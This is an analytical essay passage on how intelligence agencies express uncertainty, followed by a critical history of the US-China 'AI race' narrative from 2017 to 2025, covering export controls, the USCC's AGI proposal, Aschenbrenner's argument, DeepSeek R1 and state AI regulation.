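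The officials probably believed that the weapons existed. So did the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war, but their agreement was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because the services had been sharing reports, some of them from the same sources. Even if the officials were sincere about the threat, there is strong evidence that they misled people about how well they knew it existed.

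### Remedies, and whether they work

The 2002 estimate stated its confidence levels and recorded dissent, which are two of the usual remedies for overconfidence. But "high confidence" had no agreed meaning, and a reader had to reach page 13 to learn that the agencies knew even less about Iraq's nuclear work than they had before the 1991 war. The State Department's detailed objections to the claim about the tubes were in an annex on page 84.

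Later reforms therefore dealt with how analysts express doubt. In December 2004 Congress created the post of director of national intelligence and required the agencies to consider alternative explanations. The director issued common standards for analysis in 2007, and a 2015 revision assigned probability ranges to terms such as "likely", which now means 55% to 80%. The National Intelligence Council also began requiring agencies to vouch for the sources behind each estimate.

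An early test came in November 2007, when US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons work in 2003. Two years earlier, they had been equally confident that Iran was determined to build such weapons. The change showed that they could revise an alarming judgement about a hostile state, but critics complained that the public summary drew attention away from Iran's continuing uranium enrichment, the hardest part of making a bomb.

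The WMD Commission also wanted groups "licensed to be troublesome", whose job was to argue against the prevailing view. It warned against groups that argued only for a harder line, as Team B had in 1976.

A fourth remedy, the analysis of competing hypotheses, came from Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). An analyst draws up a table that compares each piece of evidence with every reasonable explanation, sets aside evidence that fits them all equally well, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. An analyst could have done this for the tubes in 2002.

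| Evidence | If the tubes are for rockets | If they are for centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Same alloy and dimensions as in Iraq's existing rocket | Expected | Surprising |
| Little secrecy about the purchases | Expected | Surprising |
| Tolerances stricter than rockets usually need, but looser than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges | Slightly surprising | Slightly surprising |
| Tubes could be made to work in a centrifuge | Possible | Expected |
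| Iraq says they are for rockets | Expected | Expected, as a cover story |

The CIA had relied heavily on the fourth row, but the first two are much better at separating the explanations.

Controlled tests of the method have been discouraging, although it is sensible in theory. In an experiment published in 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues gave 24 people a complicated case to analyse. The method reduced the tendency to favour evidence for a first view only among participants who had never worked as intelligence analysts.

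In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested 50 working analysts on a problem with a known correct answer. They trained some analysts in the method and asked them to use it, while the others worked however they liked. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than the untrained group's. In a 2019 paper with Ian Belton, Dhami and Mandel reported that trained analysts did not follow all the steps, and that the method might make their judgements less consistent. The two papers are not fully independent because they share authors.

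Simple arithmetic helped far more. Many analysts had given probabilities for the competing hypotheses that did not add up to 100%. Adjusting the figures so that they did, and then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61%.

Averaging forecasts and checking them against events both require numerical probabilities. In 2014, Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against events. The forecasts were very accurate, and the analysts tended to be less confident than their record justified, the opposite of the error over Iraq. The study could not show that writing down probabilities had made the forecasts accurate.

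These experiments did not test the step that went most wrong over Iraq, which was coming up with the hypotheses. In the 2018 test, the researchers gave the analysts a complete list to compare. The American agencies had to draw up their own list, and they left out the possibility that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons and was hiding the fact.

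## 2017–2022: how the story of an AI race with China began

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program made by Google-owned DeepMind, beat Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player of the board game Go. Journalists have often called the match China's "Sputnik moment", as McInerney notes in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024). In July China's cabinet, the State Council, released the *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many Americans reacted to the plan much as an earlier generation had reacted to Sputnik. A Google search for "AI arms race" found fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018.

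### What the State Council planned

The State Council began by observing that the major developed countries already treated AI as a matter of competitiveness and national security. It concluded that China had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative" (DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017, the version most English-speaking readers used). It set out its goals in three steps.

| By | Goal for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
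|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion RMB | Over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Some technologies and uses lead the world | Over 400 billion RMB | Over 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | China is the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion RMB | Over 10 trillion RMB |

The sums are targets for the size of an industry, though Western writers sometimes described the 1 trillion RMB (about $150 billion at the time) as money that Beijing was going to spend.

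The plan is a policy document rather than a law, and its translators described it as "aspirational". It set out the leadership's goals for officials and left much of the detail to others. In December 2017 the industry ministry followed with a three-year action plan that included some concrete measures of progress (text in DigiChina's *Translation*). The State Council wanted the market to dominate and companies to choose the technology. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had been investing heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, and that the bureaucracy was only now "lurching into motion".

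American readers concluded that China meant to overtake them, and the State Council's plan was strong evidence that Beijing wanted to lead in AI. The State Council wanted to build a "first-mover advantage", use AI to strengthen national defence, and have civilian and military researchers share their results. But the plan also contained some evidence that China was not yet close to leading. The State Council admitted that China still trailed the developed countries and lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. None of the plan's dated goals mentions AGI.

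China's stated intention to lead in AI drew more attention in the United States than its admission that it was behind. According to Transformer, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon said in a sponsored magazine article that the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". In 2019 Frederick Kempe, head of the Atlantic Council think tank, wrote that the United States was already falling behind. He compared China's effort to the space race and the Manhattan Project.

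### First uses of the story

Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, had apparently made the second comparison two years earlier. According to a 2026 New Yorker report, summarised in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could keep up. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at other meetings and promised proof that he never provided. The officials looked into it and found no sign of such a project, and one concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

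Kanchwala suggests that Altman may have invented the threat, but the evidence doesn't establish that. He may have heard a rumour and believed it because it suited him, as Compton seems to have done in 1942 with the story of a German chain reaction. The account also depends on what officials told a magazine nine years later. Still, a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have needed many researchers and machines, so the failure to find one was good evidence against it. The officials asked for the source of the claim before acting on it, which was rare in the earlier cases. OpenAI went on to raise its billions from Microsoft and other private investors.

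At a public Senate hearing in April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. Senators were questioning him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. He accepted that companies should get special consent for sensitive features such as facial recognition, but said that if American firms could not innovate in such areas, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

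The Pentagon wanted help from the same industry. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. The following year Mark Esper, the Secretary of Defense, cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military. The Pentagon's requests for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, though nobody can say how much of that increase was due to concern about China.

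These early appeals about AI all cited China, but for different requests: to fund OpenAI, to go easy on Facebook and to sell software to the Pentagon. In 1983 Robert Kahn of DARPA had done the reverse, changing the rival in his proposal and keeping the request much the same. The threat from China may still be real, but the people citing it had little reason to check whether it was.

### Did China have a decisive advantage in data?

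Machine-learning systems improve by finding patterns in examples, so a country with more examples might build better systems. China's State Council claimed this advantage in its 2017 plan, which listed "massive data resources" among the strengths that made up the country's "unique advantage", alongside its technical progress, huge demand and open market. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, popularized the idea in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, which compared China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil.

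Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, compared the overall AI capabilities of China and the United States in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, published in March 2018. He read and translated Chinese sources that most American commentators could not. He scored both countries on hardware, data, research and commercial activity, and gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33. China trailed on everything except data, which Ding measured by the number of mobile phone users, 1.4 billion in China against about 417 million in the United States. That is a reasonable stand-in when nothing better exists, but it mostly reflects China's larger population.

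Data collected for one purpose is often useless for another. Millions of street-camera images help a company to recognise faces, and payment records help it to spot fraud, but neither can be used to teach a system to write. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy, argued in 2019 that American companies had more varied data because they served customers worldwide. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 in 2020 mainly on English text from the public internet, which laboratories in any country could collect. Holland Michel (2023) later wrote that policymakers should question the assumption that better AI requires more data. China probably had a data advantage in facial recognition and some consumer services, but there is little evidence that it was decisive for AI as a whole.

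### Did China far outspend the United States?

In July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's intelligence chief, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. In 2019 Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold examined the government's share of this spending for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Using Chinese budget documents, they made a provisional estimate that public spending on AI research in 2018 was between $2 billion and $8.4 billion. Their estimate covered less than Jamieson's, which seems to have included spending by companies. But it did not support the idea that the Chinese government was spending tens of billions a year on AI research, and it was of the same order as what the US government planned to spend.

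The claim that China was outspending the United States lasted longer than the estimate behind it. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which sold AI services to the Pentagon, later told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. That might be defensible for some kinds of government spending, given how uncertain the Chinese figures are. But American private investment in AI was about three and a half times China's in 2022, at $47.4 billion compared with $13.4 billion, according to Stanford University's *AI Index*. Most of the leading American systems came from private companies, so a comparison of government budgets alone leaves out most of the American effort.

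### Was the contest already lost?

In October 2021 Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the Air Force's first chief software officer, told the *Financial Times* that the United States would have no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years. He said it was "already a done deal". He blamed a slow Pentagon, long debates about the ethics of AI, and American companies such as Google that were reluctant to work with the military, whereas Chinese companies had to work with their government.

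Chaillan had seen the Pentagon's software from the inside, and his complaints about it deserve respect, but they were much better evidence about the Pentagon than about China. Nine months earlier the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, had scored the United States at 44.6 out of 100 on AI, China at 32.0 and the European Union at 23.3. The United States led in research, talent and hardware, and China led in data and in the adoption of AI. These totals depend on how the scorers weighted each item, and they cannot refute a forecast about 2040. Still, the available measurements contradicted Chaillan's claim that the race was "already over" in 2021.

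### The early critics

Some researchers worried more about the effects of repeating the story than about its accuracy. In November 2017, four months after the Chinese plan appeared, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual race. Developers who believe that a rival is close behind may cut corners on safety, and governments may neglect rules or become more ready for conflict. They acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's announced ambitions, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

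*Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, also treated the arms-race story as a source of new risks. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) had objected to the idea of a two-sided contest, arguing that AI is software with many uses, more like electricity than a battleship, so many countries would compete over many different applications.

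At the time, these arguments were about what could happen, since nobody had yet shown that a company had skipped a safety test because of China. They also leave open how strong China was, because a country can be in a real race and still be unwise to talk about it constantly.

Kerry McInerney argues that the picture of China in the AI race story revives older Western images, above all the "Yellow Peril", a fear of being overrun by Asians that dates back to the nineteenth century, and the anxious fascination with Japanese technology in the 1980s. In one of her best examples, the journalist Craig Smith in 2019 traced China's data advantage to Confucius, whose teaching had supposedly left Chinese citizens to accept government data collection with "docility". Such an explanation presents a policy that Beijing might change as a permanent trait of a civilisation.

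She also describes who gets hurt. In 1982 two white men linked to the car industry in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death, apparently blaming him for Japanese competition. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88 per cent of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage.

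McInerney collected articles from Google news alerts in 2022 and 2023 and chose those that seemed relevant, so her study shows that such images occur but not how common they are. The images also can't be the whole explanation, because Americans exaggerated Soviet missiles without drawing on the Yellow Peril. And whether a writer's claim about Chinese spending is true doesn't depend on whether he is prejudiced. McInerney does not try to assess China's AI, and she calls criticism of the country's authoritarian government legitimate.

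In July 2022, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited the missile gap and the German bomb in urging officials to calmly assess new claims that a rival was ahead. The advice is sensible, but two alarms already known to be mistaken cannot show how often such claims are false.

### The commission's case

The most careful argument for alarm came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and several other members came from the technology industry. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It thought China could take the lead within a decade if current trends did not change, but it did not think the United States had already lost.

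The case for acting on that claim is strong even if China was well behind in 2021. AI has so many uses that a lasting lead could affect the economy, espionage and warfare. China's leaders had written that they wanted the lead and would use AI for defence, and they were already using it to watch the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Waiting for proof would be risky because it takes years to train engineers and build chip factories. Most of the world's advanced chips came from Taiwan, about 100 miles from the Chinese coast. Many of the proposed remedies, such as more research money and easier immigration for scientists, would be useful even if the Chinese plan failed. By the rule for precautions given earlier, a modest chance of a very large loss could justify the remedies.

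The strength of the commission's warning depends on how long a lead in AI lasts. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) set out two possibilities. If companies drive the technology, military uses may spread quickly, and the first country to develop them may gain little. If armies find it hard to adapt commercial AI, the countries that do so first may keep a real advantage, and those that fail may lose considerable power. The warning is much more persuasive in the second case, but in 2021 nobody knew which was right.

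The commission was less convincing about restraint. It opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, partly because it expected promises from Russia or China to be empty. Yet it also recommended asking both countries to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It evidently thought some promises were worth having, so it did not fully accept the inherent bad faith model. But it gave less attention to how Beijing might respond to an American build-up than to what Beijing might do without one.

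The commission wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial suppliers, and tighter limits on the sale of chip-making equipment to China. Some of its members worked for such suppliers, which is a fair reason to read its report closely.

### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department went much further, requiring a licence to sell China chips that combined very fast calculation with very fast connections to other chips. It chose these chips because companies train large AI models by linking thousands of them together. It also restricted sales of the equipment for making advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make such chips. The rule reached many chips made outside the United States, since nearly all of them depended on American tools or designs.

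The department's stated reasons were that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, and to abuse human rights through surveillance. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the broader policy. He said the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking at a conference held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work.

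It is harder to say how far AGI influenced the decision. Transformer reports that the Biden administration's policy was partly driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. It traces the controls to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission and had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. But it also reports that key members of the administration became increasingly concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the rule. Some of the officials may well have been thinking about AGI before then, but an official who expected only better missiles and surveillance could have supported the same rule for the reasons given in public.

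The controls do imply two other beliefs, and both contradict common claims from the previous five years. Restricting chips makes sense if computing power limits what a country can do in AI, but the popular story had been that data would decide the contest in China's favour. Restricting them also makes sense only if China still needed American technology, which is unlikely if the contest had been over in 2021. Two of the officials in Transformer's account, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, had worked at CSET, which had published the low estimate of Chinese spending. They had little need for the higher estimates, because their policy relied on China's weakness.

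When the department announced the rule, Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, mentioned China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That aim came from the State Council's 2017 plan, which also listed high-end chips among the things China lacked.

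## 2023–2025: the race becomes a race to superhuman AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight weeks after the export controls, and GPT-4, a much more capable model, the following March. Until then most American warnings about Chinese AI had been about weapons, surveillance and markets. As the new models improved, politicians and executives began to speak of a race to AGI.

### "China will not stop"

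On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on the risks of advanced technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. If they refused, it called on governments to impose the pause. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

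Critics had many objections to a pause, but the standard one became that it would help America's rivals. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national commission on AI, told an Australian newspaper that a six-month pause would "simply benefit China". John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in May that if America stopped, "potential adversaries overseas" would not. Two years later Vice President J. D. Vance worried that after a pause Americans might be "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson, 2026).

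The reply claims that China would carry on and that it would then catch up or overtake. The second claim was doubtful in 2023. When the Chinese search company Baidu launched its answer to ChatGPT that March, it showed a recording instead of a live demonstration. A year later, according to USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter by the congressional commission on China, industry insiders still put Chinese companies at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman said two years. If a leader with a one-year advantage stops for six months while its rival continues at the same speed, the leader is still six months ahead. Chinese companies might also have slowed down during a pause, because many were building on models that American companies had published.

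Few people offered evidence for the claim about restraint. In April 2023, during the argument over the letter, China's internet regulator published draft rules requiring a security review of chatbots. Companies now have to test a model with at least 20,000 questions and prepare thousands more that it will refuse to answer, roughly half of them about politics. The rules show that Beijing will hold back its own companies to protect the Communist Party's control, but not that it would have joined a pause on making models more capable.

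A better objection to the letter was the difficulty of verifying a pause. Jason Matheny, by then the head of the research organisation RAND, told senators that April that negotiating a verifiable international pause would be close to impossible. This objection didn't depend on China's character, because two governments that both wanted to stop would have had the same difficulty.

### Aschenbrenner's argument, premise by premise

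In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that is the fullest statement of the race narrative. He concluded that the US government would, and should, take charge of building superintelligence through a national effort he called "The Project". The table lists his premises separately.

| Premise | Does it concern China? | Main support he gave |
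|---|---|---|
| AI could do the work of an AI researcher by about 2027 | No | Past growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms, projected forward |
| Automated researchers would soon produce superintelligence | No | Many copies working at once might do ten years of research on algorithms in one year |
| Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage | No | Analogies such as the 1991 Gulf War, which a technologically superior army won quickly |
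| China could catch up | Yes, its capability | Chinese progress in chips, rapid construction of power plants, and poor security at American laboratories |
| China will make an all-out effort | Yes, its intention | His expectation of what its leaders will do once they understand AGI |
| China would not keep to a treaty while the race was close | Yes, its restraint | Either side could gain a decisive lead by cheating for a short time |

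The argument depends mostly on its first three premises, which someone could accept without having any opinion about China. These premises are disputed, particularly the second, because research may need experiments and chips as well as researchers. Even if each of the six premises were 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be only about 26%. By the rule for precautions, a 26% chance could still justify a great deal of preparation.

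Of the premises about China, the one about capability is the best supported, because people can count chip factories and power stations. The premise about intention is a forecast. Aschenbrenner wrote of what would happen when the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", which implies that in 2024 it had not. The lack of a large Chinese programme in 2024 is therefore weak evidence against his forecast, though the lack of one in 2027 would be much stronger. An openly announced American Project might also alert Beijing to AGI, so his forecast could come true because people had acted on it.

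He called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". His reason applies to any two rivals, including two democracies, and he offered little evidence about whether China had kept earlier agreements. He wanted a lead for safety as well as dominance. He argued that a two-year lead would give a country time to slow down and make its systems safe, but a two-month lead would not. This is a reasonable argument for protecting American research from theft, since better security would lengthen the lead without speeding up development. It is a weaker argument for racing if, as Arbel and Tokson maintain, rivals quickly copy each advance.

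### The commission's Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) opened its list of recommendations to Congress with a call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would provide multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. According to USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), all 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted for the full report.

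In an online discussion, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one contributor partly blamed Aschenbrenner for the commission's proposal, because many important people had read his essay. This is a guess, and the commission could have got the idea elsewhere.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, gave the reason for the proposal on the day it appeared. "China is racing towards AGI," he told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters. The commission's own chapter on AI should be the place to find the evidence. It has a good deal to report about Chinese ambition:

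- The State Council's 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030.
- State-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014, on one estimate.
- Chinese ministries wanted to raise national computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025.
- The Chinese military was buying AI for drones and surveillance. In a sample of nearly 2,000 of its contracts from 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI.

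These facts are about as likely if China just wants to lead an important industry as if it is racing to AGI. Beijing would want its own chips in either case, especially after Washington cut off the best foreign ones, and USCC itself notes that the controls spurred Chinese spending. The recommendation mentions AGI, but the chapter's pages on AI do not discuss whether China is seeking it.

Some of the commission's evidence points the other way. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models, and Baidu's chief executive complained that this wasted scarce computing power. A government racing to AGI would probably have concentrated its chips in a few places. The commission also judged that the United States led in models, advanced chips and total computing power, and that strict censorship might hold Chinese models back. It listed several Chinese moves towards talks on AI safety, but noted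 that Beijing had refused to make firm commitments on military uses.

Transformer reported that week that Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI plan, thought the Manhattan Project line was meant to attract attention, not as a serious proposal. If he was right, it succeeded, since Helberg's sentence was read around the world in a short news story. Very few of those readers would have looked for the evidence in a report of nearly 800 pages.

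### Lovely, Gwern and the best defence

In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete the same day, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that the whole report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendations. He asked Helberg for his evidence and got no answer. Lovely argued that a commission with this much time and staff would have printed good evidence that China was racing if it had any, though he did not claim to know that China wasn't.

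He also found mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Most have no bearing on what Chinese leaders want. The commission's definition of AGI matters more, because it describes systems "as good as or better than" people that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are different goals, and Congress could not have told which one it was funding.

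Lovely's evidence about China was limited. He relied partly on the 2017 plan, whose industry target looked to him like normal growth, but that plan predates ChatGPT and is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. He also quoted a specialist's view that a party document from July 2024 showed real concern about AI safety among top leaders, and warned that leaders have reasons to exaggerate their willingness to cooperate.

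He compared the report to the missile gap and noted that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, had just warned an audience in Washington of a "compute gap". The comparison fits Lehane's phrase but fits the report less well. Believers in the missile gap said that the rival was ahead or soon would be, while the commission put America ahead in AI models. The commission's unsupported claim was about China's aims, which makes that claim more like Team B's account of Soviet aims.

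Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied to Lovely with further supporting evidence. He summarised a podcast in which Steve Hsu, a physicist who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West's, described his recent meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu had found no Chinese Manhattan Project and no interest in an AI arms race. Hsu said Chinese researchers were excellent at following a proven idea but avoided daring ones, and had a "quiet confidence" that they could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough. His report deserves extra weight because it went against his usual view, but a secret programme might have been hidden from the investors, researchers and some officials he had spoken to.

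Gwern then asked what the United States would do after winning. If it reached AGI a year or two before China, China would know that AGI was possible and would start its own crash programme. The United States could sabotage that programme, bomb it, sell China the technology or enjoy a year of rapid growth. If it was unwilling to stop China from catching up, he wrote, it was hard to see the point of racing. A believer in rapid AI self-improvement could reply that a year's lead might become permanent, or that even a temporary lead would let America set safety rules, but the commission's recommendation contains neither argument.

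The best defence of the recommendation is that, if AGI is as powerful as its builders think, waiting for proof that China is racing could be a terrible mistake. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), the commissioner Michael Kuiken said he had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead. The first Soviet atomic bomb and the size of the Soviet germ weapons programme had both surprised Washington.

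This is a case for precaution, and it would have been stronger if the commission had made it openly. A precaution has to be weighed against its own dangers and the rival's reaction. When Axios asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would take "American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He was addressing who should own the system if anyone can control it, not whether anyone can. His rule also excludes reassuring evidence, because an intelligence report that China was not racing would be the kind he advised against relying on.

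Another possible defence is that the evidence was secret. The commission received classified briefings and put some of its findings in a classified annex. The subjects it named in public included Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese surveillance from overhead, but not AGI. The list gave only examples, so it can't rule out secret evidence, but Helberg stated his claim publicly as fact.

USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the definition of AGI but adds a different warning, arguing that Chinese factories could use open models to generate valuable industrial data without the best chips. China could gain this advantage without trying to build AGI, and even successful controls on training compute might not prevent it.

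### DeepSeek's R1 as a test

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the founder of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek started with an existing language model, V3, gave it many mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct answers. Over many attempts, the model learned to work for longer and to correct its own mistakes. OpenAI had shown that this approach worked with a preview of its o1 model in September 2024, but had kept its methods secret.

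In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched o1. It scored 79.8% to o1's 79.2% on a hard American mathematics competition, and 71.5% to o1's 75.7% on graduate-level science questions. Anyone could download the model, so outsiders were able to confirm that it was very good.

The cost was less clear. DeepSeek reported that training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company later put the extra training for R1 at $294,000. The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek stated that it left out earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Many commentators compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American laboratories. Dario Amodei, the head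 of the American AI company Anthropic, instead compared it with the cost of training one of Anthropic's models, which he put at a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, thought the saving was real but roughly in line with the usual fall in costs.

Several people had already said what they expected of Chinese AI.

| Who | Expectation before R1 | What R1 showed |
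|---|---|---|
| USCC, November 2024 | American models were a year or two ahead, and the controls would help preserve the lead in computing power | The lead in reasoning models was a matter of months; the lead in computing power remained |
| Hsu, as Gwern reported him | Chinese laboratories would follow American breakthroughs well, after a few years | They followed well, and much faster |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | China could catch up by stealing secrets and building on a vast scale | DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips for V3; OpenAI accused it of copying its models' answers |
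| Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, 2023 | If China could not buy American chips, it would build its own | Nothing, because DeepSeek trained on Nvidia chips |

R1 was more capable than expected, which should have reduced people's confidence in a long American lead. It was weak evidence about the Chinese state, however. A government programme would have made a strong Chinese model more likely, but DeepSeek had private funding and a founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had talked openly of pursuing AGI.

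Commentators nevertheless drew confident and incompatible conclusions about policy. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. Critics of the export controls said they had failed. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) presents the controls as failing in either of two cases. If DeepSeek had obeyed them, Chinese companies could innovate without the best American chips. If it had smuggled chips through Singapore, as a House committee concluded, the controls did not work.

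That argument omits that Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until Washington tightened its October 2022 rule a year later. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the original rule by slowing the connections between chips. DeepSeek's success with H800s shows that the first version of the controls had a large gap, but it is little evidence about the tighter version, whose effects would take years to appear as Chinese companies needed new chips.

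Supporters of export controls also used R1 to make their case. Amodei argued that R1 made the controls more important, because a laboratory this capable would do much more with millions of chips. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "quite helpful" as the administration considered tighter controls. Liang had given them some support in 2024, when he said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. David Sacks, the White House adviser, cited R1 to defend the cancellation of President Biden's order on AI. In March, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed the American lead was narrowing, and asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted work.

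A narrow lead can also be a reason to keep safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and infers that giving up safety rules would gain only a few months' advantage. Arbel and Tokson add that OpenAI's release of o1 showed competitors where to direct their efforts, so moving faster may help a rival catch up. The percentages are differences in scores, which can understate differences on difficult tasks. Abiri and Sacks did not disagree about whether DeepSeek was good, but about how burdensome regulation is and how much a few months' lead matters, and R1 was not a test of either question.

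### Regulation, from Sacramento to the White House

Opponents of a California AI bill had already argued that regulation would help China. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut their models down. They could have been sued if they failed to take reasonable care and a model caused a catastrophe.

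OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. They said it would discourage companies from publishing open models and drive start-ups out of the state. Many of their objections, like these, had nothing to do with China, but OpenAI also cited American competitiveness and national security as reasons to leave such rules to the federal government. Anthropic, which had criticised an earlier draft, thought the benefits of the final version probably outweighed its drawbacks.

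Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. DeepSeek's R1, released four months later, gave his argument some support, since the company's figures put the model far below the bill's threshold. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

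By then the China argument had moved to Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. China was central to the campaign for this moratorium. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called it "important in the race against China", and advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

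The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. State governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected to losing their powers, and some senators were worried about its effects on children and musicians. Josh Hawley, a Republican who had responded to R1 with a bill to cut American AI off from China, was among the moratorium's leading opponents. His example suggests that fear of China does not naturally lead to deregulation, because senators could believe in the race and still decide that state laws against fake images of children would not make the United States lose it.

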